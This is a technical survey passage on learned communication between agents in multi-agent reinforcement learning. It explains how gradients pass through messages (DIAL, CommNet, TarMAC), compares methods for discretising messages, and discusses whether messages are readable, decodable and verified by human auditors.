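# Differentiable communication and human-auditable messages in multi-agent learning

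## Continuous messages, discrete messages and what it takes to audit them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, usually neural networks, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. The environment responds to their actions with a reward, a number that measures how well things are going, and training adjusts the networks to increase it. When agents share a goal but none of them sees the whole situation, communication helps, so many systems include a channel that carries messages from one agent's network to another's. Sometimes the designers decide in advance what the messages mean. In other systems the agents develop their own messages during training, which may be words, arbitrary symbols, or lists of numbers that no person can interpret.

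### A speaker, a listener and three landmarks

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, trained agents on about the simplest task that needs a message. Three landmarks of different colours lie on a plane, and one is the target. The speaker agent sees the target's colour but cannot move. The listener agent sees the landmarks and can move, but cannot see which one is the target. In Farama's *Simple Speaker Listener*, a maintained version of the task, the speaker observes 3 numbers and the listener observes 11, which give its own velocity, the relative positions of the landmarks and the speaker's message. At each of 25 steps the listener stands still or moves left, right, up or down. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) uses a close variant in which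 both agents receive the same reward, the negative squared distance from the listener to the target.

The standard model of such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it formally. The environment is in some state $s$. All agents act at once, the state changes with a probability that depends on the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, each agent receives its own observation with partial information about the state, and the team receives one reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that it takes action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of its own actions and observations. The team looks for the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. In the worst case, finding an exact solution takes polynomial time if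 every agent sees the full state, but roughly doubly exponential time if each has only its own view.

In this model, a message is a special kind of action. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) separate environment actions, which change the world, from communication actions, which other agents observe but which have no direct effect on the world or the reward. They point out that agents have a reason to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees only part of the environment.

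A sender gets no reward for a useful message unless the receiver already interprets it correctly, and the receiver can't learn what messages mean until the sender uses them consistently. Both rarely happen at once by chance. One test problem in the same paper is a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through the position of a light switch, a one-bit message. One of them must announce when all have visited. With four prisoners and ten days, a single agent has $4^{88572}$ possible policies.

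### Training together and acting apart

The usual way around this is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state, the other agents' actions and their network parameters. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations and whatever messages the task allows. Amato traces the idea through the planning literature to the team decision theory of the 1950s and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is still the dominant approach to cooperative problems. A common form adds a critic, a network $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that estimates future reward from the full state and everyone's actions. The critic is used to train the policies and then discarded.

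On the landmark task, Lowe and colleagues first tried standard algorithms in which each agent learns separately, including deep Q-learning and ordinary actor-critic methods, and all of them failed. The listener learned to ignore the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks. With three equally likely targets and no information about which is correct, the average of their positions minimises the expected squared distance. OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) explains that after inconsistent messages the listener's weights on the message went to 0, the listener "effectively deafening itself", and the speaker then received no feedback on what it sent. Forcing the listener to use the message did not help, because the speaker still had no indication of which messages would have been relevant. With a centralised critic, the listener reached the target 84.0% of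 the time.

A critic does not change the channel itself. A more direct remedy is to train the speaker through its message, which is an output of the speaker's network and an input to the listener's. Networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to compute how a small change in each parameter would change the error. If the message is a vector of real numbers, this calculation can continue past the listener's input, through the message and into the speaker's network. The speaker's parameters then change according to how its message affected the listener's error. A channel that permits this is called differentiable. Foerster and colleagues used this method in 2016 by replacing the communication action during training with a direct connection between the two networks.

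### Numbers, symbols and the internal states of language models

A continuous message consists of real numbers, while a discrete message consists of symbols from a finite set, such as bits, code entries or words. In the Farama task, the speaker sends either one of three symbols or three real numbers between 0 and 1. To send a symbol, the speaker's network scores the options and a selection step picks one. A tiny change in the scores almost always leaves the pick unchanged, so the derivative of the pick with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere. Where the pick does change, it jumps and has no derivative. Backpropagating the listener's error through the selection step therefore gives the speaker no useful gradient. Foerster and colleagues had agents send a noisy real number during training and, at execution, a single bit equal to 1 if the number was above zero. Other estimators pass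 some gradient through a discrete message.

Teams of language models raise the same choice. Typically one model plans, another criticises, a third writes code, and they exchange text. Four terms recur, and Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of alternatives to text, defines the last three with some care:

- A *token* is an item from the model's fixed vocabulary, a word or a piece of one. Text is a sequence of tokens, so a text message is discrete.
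- An *embedding* is the vector that stands for a token at the input of the model's first layer.
- A *hidden state* is the vector that a complete layer (a transformer block) outputs for a token. It reflects the surrounding context as well as the token.
- The *KV cache* holds the key and value vectors that every attention layer has computed for the text so far. The model consults these stored vectors when it produces each later token.

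A latent message is a continuous message taken from one of these internal states. Liu attributes its appeal to capacity. A single token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, while a hidden state of 4,096 or more 32-bit numbers has a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the hidden state's advantage, because a receiver may use very little of what the state can store and, as Liu acknowledges, a text message can contain as many tokens as the sender likes.

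Some latent messages are also easier for a person to inspect than others. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) studies KV caches in which a position that came from an input token still has a token ID, so a person can at least look up the word behind it. A position that came from a latent step, in which the model continues its computation without producing a word, has no ID and exists only as a vector.

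### Readable, decodable, verified

A message is auditable if a person, with or without tools, can establish what it conveyed to the receiver and check it. The term covers several properties. A message is *readable* if a person understands it unaided, as with "the target is blue". It is *decodable* if a trained reader or a translation can recover stated content from it. It is *verified* if an intervention shows that it changes the receiver's behaviour in the way the content implies. In the landmark task, the intervention would be to replace "blue" with "red", keep everything else the same, and see whether the listener heads for the red landmark.

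A message can be discrete without being readable, and readable without affecting the receiver in the way its reading suggests. Foerster and colleagues gave two agents a handwritten digit each and rewarded them for naming the other's digit. The agents could communicate only by sending one bit per step. The researchers then sampled 1,000 episodes, tabulated the bit that an agent sent at each step for each digit, and found a binary code. People can read the messages only with the table. In this case there is also reason to think the receiver uses the code as the table suggests, since it has no other source of information about its partner's digit.

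Fluent text can fail in the opposite way, when an agent ignores a message that a human can easily read. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring teams of language models, draws on a taxonomy of their failures by Cemri and colleagues in which "Ignored Other Agent's Input" is a separate category. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists ignored corrections among the causes of failure, along with premature consensus. The log of such a conversation contains the correction in clear English, so someone who reads only that message would conclude that the team had dealt with the error.

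To describe a message that is decodable but has no effect, it helps to have two terms from the literature on emergent codes, the mappings from situations to messages that agents invent in training. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, define *positive signalling* as a statistical dependence between the messages an agent sends and its own observations or actions. *Positive listening* means that there is some message $m$ for which the receiver behaves differently than it would on a message of zeros:

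$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0,$$

where the distance is between the trajectories to be expected under the policy. A case from *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the second definition concrete: one agent finds the prey and broadcasts, and a second agent, blind by design, reverses direction and heads towards it on the next step.

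The 2019 experiments show that signalling can appear without listening. Two agents exchanged messages before playing matrix games, in which a table gives each player's payoff for every pair of actions. Their interests overlapped only in part, unlike those of agents with a shared reward. When the payoffs changed every round, the messages came to predict the sender's next action, and an observer could have decoded them. But varying the message barely changed the receiver's choice. In 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the measured influence was within 2% of the value that corresponds to no effect. Agents were then trained with their messages replaced by random ones before delivery. The mutual information between a sender's message and its action was still 0.198 in the smallest games, against 0.202 with the real channel.

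The link was a by-product of the architecture. The same layers fed both the action and the message, so the two correlated. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028. The receiver had little to gain from the messages anyway, because it could see the payoffs and use them to predict what the other player would do.

Passing the test for positive listening does not verify a message's meaning. A listener that swerved left at every message would pass, whatever the messages were supposed to mean. The comparison with zeroed messages has another weakness. Lowe and colleagues warn that networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs and may fail on zeros even if the real messages contain nothing useful. A better score does not prove that the messages carry useful content either. With language models, *Draft-KV* (2026) reports that a frozen interface given mismatched messages keeps 93–96% of the accuracy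 it has with the right ones.

### What learning costs

Three quantities describe how efficiently agents learn: the time they need, the score they reach, and the tuning that the method requires.

Time to learn is the number of episodes, or the amount of computation, that agents need to reach a given score. The prisoners' riddle shows why it has to be measured separately from the final score. With three prisoners, all four methods that Foerster and colleagues compared found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, but the one that sent gradients through the channel and used a single network for all agents got there substantially faster. With four prisoners, the methods' final scores differed too, and agents that learned separately without channel gradients did no better than agents that could not communicate. Foerster and colleagues express scores as a fraction of what agents could earn if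 they saw the true state, which shows how much of the missing information the messages supplied.

Tuning is easier to overlook, because a learning curve plotted with the right settings does not include the runs it took to find them. The 2016 method adds noise to the message during training so that its values separate into two groups and survive the later conversion to bits. Someone has to choose the amount of noise. The 2016 paper reports a standard deviation of 2 in general, which it describes as essential for good performance, and 0.5 for the digit game.

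Arguments for latent messages often begin with the computation a trained system uses when it runs, which is separate from how efficiently it learns. Liu estimates that sending text takes roughly twice as much computation as generating it, because the sender produces the tokens and the receiver processes them again. Liu declines to rank methods by results reported in different papers, because the models, hardware and baselines differ. Comparisons of learning efficiency need the same caution.

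For now, people can read most of the messages between deployed agents. Deployed multi-agent systems coordinate exclusively in natural language, according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), and Liu notes that the resulting trace also serves as an audit log. But research on continuous channels is growing quickly. A designer can let the receiver's error flow through a continuous message, force the message into symbols or words, or leave it continuous and build tools to read and test it. We can compare these approaches by whether the messages are readable, decodable or verified, and by how much achieving this lengthens learning, adds tuning or lowers the final score.

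## How gradients pass from receiver to sender

Foerster and colleagues compared training a sender on the team's reward with training it on the receiver's error, which flows back through the message. Both methods use the same network design, and in both the agents exchange bits after training, so most of the difference in results comes from the training signal.

### Learning messages from reward

In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is an action like any other. Each agent learns by Q-learning, in which a network estimates, for every available action, the total reward the team can expect if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. This estimate is the action's Q-value. A RIAL network outputs one Q-value for each environment action and one for each possible message. Training repeats these steps:

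1. The agent combines its observation, the messages that the others sent at the previous step, its own last action and message, and its memory of the episode.
2. It picks the environment action and the message with the highest Q-values. With probability 0.05 it picks at random instead, so that it keeps exploring.
3. The environment returns a reward $r$, and the other agents read the message at the next step.
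4. For the action and for the message, the learning algorithm computes a target, $r$ plus the highest Q-value at the next step, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the target and the estimate.

No error signal passes from one agent to another, so the sender learns whether a message was useful only by sending it and seeing what reward follows. Foerster and colleagues made two changes to standard deep Q-learning that proved essential for performance. They switched off experience replay, the reuse of stored episodes, because old episodes reflect how the other agents used to behave. They also gave each agent its own last action and message as inputs.

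### Learning messages from the receiver's error

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the agents' networks directly and does not assign Q-values to messages. During training, the receiver's network takes the sender's real number as an input, after noise and a squashing function are applied. The receiver uses this number and its other inputs to calculate the Q-values of its environment actions, so its squared error is a differentiable function of the message.

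Let $\delta_t^a$ be the Q-learning error of agent $a$ at step $t$, and let $\mu_t^a$ be the derivative of all later squared errors with respect to the message $\hat m_t^a$ that the agent sends at that step. The message changes the other agents' Q-values at step $t+1$, and therefore their errors. It also changes the messages they send at step $t+1$, which affect errors further in the future. Adding up both effects gives

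$$\mu_t^a = \sum_{a' \neq a} \left[ \frac{\partial (\delta_{t+1}^{a'})^2}{\partial \hat m_t^a} + \frac{\partial \hat m_{t+1}^{a'}}{\partial \hat m_t^a}\, \mu_{t+1}^{a'} \right].$$

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode, where $\mu$ is zero because no agent reads the last message. The algorithm multiplies $\mu_t^a$ by the derivative of the message with respect to the sender's parameters and adds the result to the gradient of the sender's own Q-learning error. The formula omits the effect of a message that the receiver stores in its recurrent memory and uses several steps later, although backpropagation through the whole episode captures this effect. The final update in the published pseudocode adds the gradient of a squared error, but gradient descent has to subtract it.

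Foerster and colleagues argue that gradients from the receiver give the sender a richer signal than reward does. If a message has four bits, RIAL needs 16 outputs, one for each possible message, and at each step it gets an error only for the message it sent. DIAL needs four outputs and gets a derivative for each, which shows whether raising or lowering that output would reduce the receiver's error. The sender can therefore improve a message without first trying the alternatives.

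### When the reward averages to zero

A small game in the paper's appendix shows a case in which reward gives the sender nothing to learn from. Each of two agents sees a random digit, $s_1$ or $s_2$, which is 0 or 1. Agent 1 sends a message and agent 2 then chooses between two actions, here numbered $a_2 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$. The reward is

$$r = (-1)^{s_1 + s_2 + a_2}.$$

If agent 2 knew $s_1$, it could earn +1 every time by making the sum even. At the start of training, its action does not depend on the message, so every message earns agent 1 a reward of zero when averaged over agent 2's observation and action. The Q-values of all messages and the expected error are then zero, and RIAL gives agent 1 no reason to prefer one message to another. Agent 2 also has no reason to respond to the messages, because they don't yet reveal $s_1$.

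The receiver's gradient does not cancel. The following receiver is not from the paper; it is a linear one constructed for illustration. Agent 2 estimates

$$Q = w \cdot m \cdot (-1)^{s_2 + a_2},$$

with $w = 0.1$, and agent 1 initially sends $m = 0$ whatever it sees. The derivative of the squared error $(Q - r)^2$ with respect to the message is $2(Q - r)\,\partial Q/\partial m$. If agent 1 has seen $s_1 = 0$, there are four equally likely cases:

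| $s_2$ | $a_2$ | Reward $r$ | $Q - r$ | $\partial Q/\partial m$ | Gradient for the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The rewards add up to zero, but the gradient is −0.2 each time because the derivative of $Q$ changes sign whenever the reward does, so their product stays the same. If $s_1 = 1$, all the rewards flip sign and the gradient is +0.2, so in general it is $-0.2 \cdot (-1)^{s_1}$. Gradient descent raises the message when agent 1 sees a 0 and lowers it when agent 1 sees a 1, so the message begins to reveal the digit.

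Multiplying out the squared error gives $(wm - (-1)^{s_1})^2$, which no longer contains $s_2$ or $a_2$. With a learning rate of 0.5, one update moves the message to +0.1 for $s_1 = 0$ and −0.1 for $s_1 = 1$. An update to the receiver then raises $w$ from 0.1 to about 0.2, which roughly doubles the next gradient for the message. The two agents continue to reinforce each other until $wm$ equals $(-1)^{s_1}$. $Q$ then equals the reward, and agent 2 can pick the winning action.

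If $w = 0$, however, the gradient for the message is zero, and agent 1 learns nothing. If $m$ is also zero, the gradient for $w$ is zero too, and neither agent learns. Random initial weights make an exact zero unlikely, and the sign of $w$ doesn't matter, since a negative $w$ leads to the opposite code. But a receiver that has stopped using the message, like the listener in the landmark task whose weights on the message fell to zero, passes no gradient back. DIAL gives the sender a useful signal only if the receiver's network already depends on the message a little, even in an arbitrary way.

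### The light switch and the digit games

In the prisoners' riddle, the team earns 1 if a prisoner correctly announces that everyone has visited the room, −1 if the announcement is wrong, and 0 if nobody makes one. Foerster and colleagues ran RIAL and DIAL with a separate network for each agent and with one network that all agents share. With three prisoners, all four combinations reached the optimum, and sharing a network sped up both methods.

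With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network did best. DIAL with separate networks performed about as well as RIAL with a shared one, and only RIAL with separate networks gained nothing from the channel. Foerster and colleagues take this as evidence that the gradient is a richer and more robust source of information. The results are equally evidence for parameter sharing, which made up for the missing gradient on this task. Sharing a network leaves far fewer parameters to learn, and the agents do not have to arrive at the same protocol independently.

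The methods differ more clearly in the games with handwritten digits. In one of them, each of two players sees a digit in red or green and can send the other a single bit before both choose a binary action. A player can use the bit to report either its digit's parity (odd or even) or its colour. Knowing the partner's parity lets a player secure 2 points, and knowing the partner's colour secures 1. Without any information the expected reward is zero, for the same reason as in the appendix game. RIAL fluctuated around poor solutions, and DIAL scored far higher.

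In the other game, described in the previous section, the players exchange digits one bit at a time. They need at least four bits to distinguish ten digits, and the only reward comes at the fifth step. RIAL failed to learn, while DIAL reached the optimal protocol. Foerster and colleagues attribute DIAL's success partly to gradients that connect an early message to a reward several steps later. In both digit games, DIAL needed parameter sharing to reach the best protocol.

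These results favour the gradient, but they are averages over "several runs" of small games whose designers made sure that messages were necessary.

### Messages that stay continuous when the agents act

DIAL's agents end up sending bits. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced a network called CommNet, in which messages remain vectors of real numbers after training. Each agent $j$ has a hidden state $h_j$, a vector that summarises what it has seen. Before acting, the agents go through several communication steps. At each step, an agent combines its hidden state with an incoming vector $c_j$, and its next incoming vector is the average of the other agents' new hidden states. With a star for the new values,

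$$h_j^{*} = f(h_j, c_j), \qquad c_j^{*} = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{k \neq j} h_k^{*},$$

where $f$ is a small neural network and $J$ is the number of agents. Averaging means that agents can join or leave without any change to the network. The whole team is effectively one large network in which each agent occupies some of the units.

In most of the experiments, CommNet learns by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely if the reward afterwards was higher than expected. The probability of an agent's action depends on the hidden states of all the others, so backpropagation adjusts the senders as well. Reward still determines which actions to reinforce, but the gradient determines how each message changes to make them more likely. In one simple game, five agents, drawn at random from 500, each have to pull a different one of five levers, and each sees only its own ID number. After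 training on reward, the number of distinct levers they pulled averaged 94% of the maximum, against 59% without communication. Training on the correct actions instead raised the figure to 99%.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also compared CommNet with agents that sampled a symbol and learned from reward which one to send, much as in RIAL. The agents drove cars through a junction and saw only their immediate surroundings. An episode failed if any cars collided. The table gives percentage failure rates, with standard deviations over five runs.

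| Junction and network type | No communication | Symbols learned from reward | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, feedforward | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 2.2 ± 0.6 |
| Standard, simple recurrent | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 1.4 |
| Standard, LSTM (recurrent with gated memory) | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |
| Easy, feedforward | 15.8 ± 12.5 | 1.1 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Hard, simple recurrent | 26.9 ± 6.0 | 28.2 ± 5.7 | 22.5 ± 6.1 |

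CommNet had the lowest failure rate in every row. On the hard version, with four connected junctions and up to 20 cars, its advantage is about the size of the variation between runs. The comparison also isolates the effect of the gradient less well than the one between RIAL and DIAL, because a CommNet agent receives an average of 50-number vectors, while an agent in the symbol condition learns only which symbols the others sent. The gap therefore reflects both the gradient and the larger message.

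An average treats all messages alike, whether or not they matter to the receiver. TarMAC, by Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaces it with attention. Each message consists of a value $v_i$, which holds the content, and a signature $k_i$, which describes the kind of agent it is meant for. The receiver $j$ produces a query $q_j$, and the weight of each message is

$$\alpha_{ji} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

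where $d_k$ is the length of the signature and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The receiver's input is the weighted sum of the values. Every operation is differentiable, so the agents learn whom to address and what to send from the same gradient. They also share one policy network and train with a central critic.

On the hard traffic junction, 74.1% of episodes succeeded without communication, 78.9% with CommNet and 84.6% with TarMAC. When agents exchanged messages twice before each action, TarMAC reached 97.1%. A second round helped much more than a longer message, and a message of one real number did almost as well as a message of 64. In a search task, attention did better than averaging when the agents had different targets (85.8% against 82.4%) but made no difference when all four looked for the same one (89.5% for both). The attention weights show which messages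 a receiver weighted heavily, but the messages themselves are still vectors that people can't read.

Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) write in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* that attention is now the standard choice. They also note that in designs such as CommNet, one vector serves as both the agent's working representation and its message, so shrinking the message to save bandwidth also shrinks what the agent can use to choose its own actions. Their system, SLIM, compresses the message in a separate module, and they report only a small loss as bandwidth falls. A designer can therefore shorten a continuous message, which might make it easier to examine, without necessarily weakening the policy.

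### What the gradient requires

Backpropagating the receiver's error to the sender requires the receiver's parameters and the intermediate values its network computed. The sender needs only the derivative of the error with respect to each number in its message, but someone with access to the receiver has to supply it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, describes continuous communication as turning the multi-agent system into a single large network. This kind of training is practical when one developer trains a team of robots in a simulator. It is much harder when different companies own the agents, or when an agent has to work with a partner it did not train with.

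The original form of DIAL also has to process each episode in full to keep the chain of gradients intact. Many reinforcement learning methods instead train on stored transitions, which are single steps drawn from different episodes. To combine the two, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had to store whole episodes separately and mark the steps at which a message got through.

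Lo and colleagues also tested what happens when the agents first have to find the channel. A receiver must leave a maze through one of two exits. Only the sender, in another room, knows which is correct, and its messages arrive only when both agents are in working phone booths. The correct exit earns 1 and the wrong one −0.5, so guessing earns 0.25 on average. Standard methods never did better than guessing. The researchers succeeded by first rewarding the sender for reaching places where its actions could change what the receiver observed, and then training with DIAL. DIAL without the extra reward did no better than guessing, since no gradient can pass through a channel that nobody has used. The extra reward without DIAL also did no better, which is evidence that the gradient helps, although it comes from four runs on one small maze.

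The agents also need shared interests. DIAL changes the sender so that the receiver makes smaller errors, which makes sense if both receive the same reward. A sender competing with the receiver would learn to give its opponent useful information. Das and colleagues note that attention does not prevent this, because the weight on a message is small but never zero, so some information always leaks. They therefore combined TarMAC with IC3Net, an earlier system in which each agent learns from its own reward and decides at every step whether to send a message. In a game where ten predators search for prey, the combination took 41.7 steps on average, compared with 52.4 for IC3Net alone and 76.5 for CommNet.

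Even when agents share interests, a message can reduce the receiver's error without increasing the reward, for example by helping the receiver predict a bad outcome without helping to avoid it. In the games above, reducing the error and increasing the reward coincide, because a receiver that accurately predicts the reward of each action can choose the best one.

### Larger tasks since 2025

Recent work on larger tasks offers only indirect evidence about the gradient's advantage, because most of it compares learned messages with a different kind of system. Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) report the closest test of DIAL itself in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. Each agent defends one part of a simulated computer network, and agents can send one another a single bit. The baseline is QMIX, which uses the state of the whole network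 during training but sends no messages. In the simplest games, DIAL learned more slowly and finished slightly behind, with a mean return of −4.9 against −4.2 (returns are penalties, so closer to zero is better). Contractor and colleagues expected this, since DIAL's agents have to learn messages as well as actions.

DIAL did better in the harder games, in which the agents detected only half of the attacks and could also block traffic. Its return was −3.6 against −7.8 in a small network and −26.4 against −43.4 in a large one. Messages longer than one bit did not help. Part of the advantage may come from a rule that let an agent investigate its machines whenever it received a message, even if it had detected nothing itself. Agents that send no messages cannot benefit from that rule. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the gradient from the value of having a channel, because no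 version of the agents learned messages from reward.

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained messages on reward, though with only two agents, which had to reach different goals on a grid. Each agent sampled one bit per step and sent it to the other. The messages affected behaviour, with one agent moving up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1, but they hardly affected the score. Replacing every message with a 0 lowered the success rate from 89.4% to 88.6% when the agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.9% to 30.3% when they could see only part of it. Hill and colleagues found that messages built from an agent's predicted future path worked and scaled better. Their results are consistent with the difficulty of learning from reward alone, but they did not try passing a gradient through the same one-bit channel.

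*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) provides more direct evidence that extra communication can reduce the experience agents need. In its experiment, six agents each control one joint of a simulated running robot and exchange learned messages only with neighbouring joints. The agents needed less experience to learn when information was passed along for three hops instead of one, and with six hops they did better than a baseline that used global information during training. The experiment leaves open how much of this benefit depends on the gradient.

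In large teams, deciding whether to send a message and to whom becomes a separate problem. These choices are discrete, so the gradient that improves a message's content does not directly improve them. With $N$ agents there are $2^{N(N-1)}$ possible patterns of who sends to whom, or $2^{9900}$ for 100 agents. Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026), in *SCoUT*, note that researchers have typically demonstrated learned communication with about 10 to 100 agents, and report that earlier methods get worse as teams grow to several hundred. It also becomes hard to tell which of many messages affected the outcome. SCoUT therefore estimates each message's value separately. It predicts the recipient's reward given all the messages received, predicts it again with that one message removed, and uses the difference to train the decisions to send and to choose a recipient. In the paper's experiments,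 this separate signal was critical to performance at scale, even though SCoUT also trains message content end to end.

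## Forcing messages into discrete symbols while keeping the gradient

DIAL's agents exchange real numbers during training and bits afterward. The sender's network outputs a number $x$, and the bit is $H(x)$, which is 1 if $x$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Like any step that picks a symbol, this threshold passes no useful gradient back to the sender.

To train through this step, researchers replace the threshold with a smoother function, either in the forward pass, which computes the message, or only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The methods differ in what the receiver gets during training, which function the backward pass differentiates, and what the agents send after training. The receiver may misinterpret messages sent after training if they differ from those it was trained on. The gradient is only an approximation when the backward pass differentiates a function other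 than the one that produced the message.

### Noise and a sigmoid

Foerster and colleagues built DIAL around a discretise/regularise unit, or DRU. During training, the receiver gets $s(x+n)$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise and $s(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This function is smooth, so the backward pass can differentiate it directly. After training, the unit sends $H(x)$ instead.

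If the sender outputs 0.4 and there is no noise, the receiver gets $s(0.4) = 0.60$ in training but 1 in use, and it may not respond to a 1 as it learned to respond to 0.60. The mismatch can be worse, because a real number can carry much more than one bit. An agent could report any of ten digits in a single message by sending 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. After the switch to bits, five of the digits would become 0 and the other five 1. Foerster and colleagues call this over-encoding.

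Noise makes such fine distinctions unreliable. With a standard deviation of 2, the value they generally used, it affects outputs of different sizes as follows:

| Sender's output $x$ | Training message without noise | Message in use | Chance that noise flips the sign of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1 | 2% |

When the sender outputs 0.4, the training message falls on the wrong side of 0.5 almost as often as on the right side. The sender can communicate reliably only by moving its outputs away from zero, which also brings the training messages close to 0 or 1. In the light-switch riddle, the outputs separated into two groups when noise was added, whereas they had clustered in the middle without it.

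The same effect slows early learning, when outputs are still small. In an eight-bit message, the noise leaves all eight signs unchanged about 1% of the time if every output has magnitude 0.4, and 83% of the time if every output has magnitude 4. Until the outputs grow, the receiver can learn little from the messages, and a receiver that makes little use of them sends back only a weak gradient.

Foerster and colleagues calculate that when the noise has a standard deviation above 2, the receiver can reliably distinguish only two levels, so the channel carries one bit. Less noise is enough if the agents gain nothing by over-encoding, which means packing extra information into the real number they send during training. The researchers tested a standard deviation of 0.5 in the game in which agents exchange digits one bit at a time. When the agents could send the four bits that ten digits require,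 they scored at least as high after the switch to bits as in training. When they could send only one bit, their score fell to about 70% of the training score because they had over-encoded. The right noise level therefore depends on how much the agents would gain by sending more than the channel allows, which a designer may not know in advance.

### Sending real bits during training

The *straight-through estimator* sends the bit $H(x)$ during both training and use. In the backward pass, it treats the threshold as an identity function, with a derivative of 1. Suppose the sender outputs −0.3, so the message is 0, but the receiver would do better with a 1. Each update then raises the output a little until it crosses zero and the bit changes. The gradient is inaccurate, since moving from −0.3 to −0.2 doesn't change the message, but it points in a useful direction. The receiver gets real, noise-free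 bits from the start, but a given output always produces the same bit, so the sender never tries the other one by chance.

*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste et al., 2023) combines this method with the DRU. In the resulting *straight-through DRU* (ST-DRU), the receiver gets the noisy bit $H(x+n)$ during training, while the backward pass uses the derivative of the smooth function $s(x+n)$. If the sender outputs $x = 0.4$ and the noise has standard deviation 2, the receiver gets a 1 58% of the time and a 0 otherwise.

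In *Gumbel-softmax*, the sender's network assigns a probability to each symbol in a vocabulary. Adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and picking the symbol with the largest total is equivalent to sampling a symbol with those probabilities. Picking the largest is not differentiable, so during training the method uses a softmax instead, which spreads weight over all the symbols. A temperature setting, $\tau$, controls the spread, and at low temperatures nearly all the weight falls on one symbol.

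For a single bit, Vanneste and colleagues set the probability of a 1 to $s(x)$. The log-probabilities of 1 and 0 then differ by $x$, and the difference $\ell$ between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution. The training message therefore simplifies to $s((x+\ell)/\tau)$, which is the DRU's formula with a different kind of noise and a temperature. The logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so at a temperature of 1 the two methods behave similarly in training.

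They differ more after training. In this implementation, Gumbel-softmax keeps its noise after training, so an output of 0.4 still produces a 0 in 40% of cases, and an output of 4 does so in about 2%. The method doesn't require this noise, since a designer could always send the more probable symbol. The *straight-through Gumbel-softmax* (ST-GS) sends the randomly drawn bit during training too, and uses the softmax only in the backward pass.

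### Randomised encoding

All of these gradients are biased for a channel that carries bits. The DRU's gradient is exact for the noisy real number that the receiver gets in training, but the agents don't send that number in use. Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, found a way to avoid the bias. The sender's output $z$ lies between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into $K$ intervals of width $\delta = 1/K$, one for each symbol. The procedure is the same in training and in use:

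1. The sender and the receiver draw the same random number $\varepsilon$ between $-\delta/2$ and $+\delta/2$. They don't have to communicate to do this if both run the same pseudorandom number generator from the same seed.
2. The sender adds $\varepsilon$ to $z$ and sends the number $m$ of the interval that contains the sum.
3. The receiver takes the centre of interval $m$ and subtracts $\varepsilon$. (A special rule covers sums that fall outside the range.)

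With four symbols, each interval is 0.25 wide. Suppose $z = 0.40$. If $\varepsilon = 0.07$, the sum is 0.47, which falls in the second interval. That interval's centre is 0.375, so the receiver reconstructs 0.375 − 0.07 = 0.305. If $\varepsilon = 0.12$, the sum is 0.52, which falls in the third interval, and the receiver reconstructs 0.625 − 0.12 = 0.505. The average reconstruction over all values of $\varepsilon$ is exactly 0.40.

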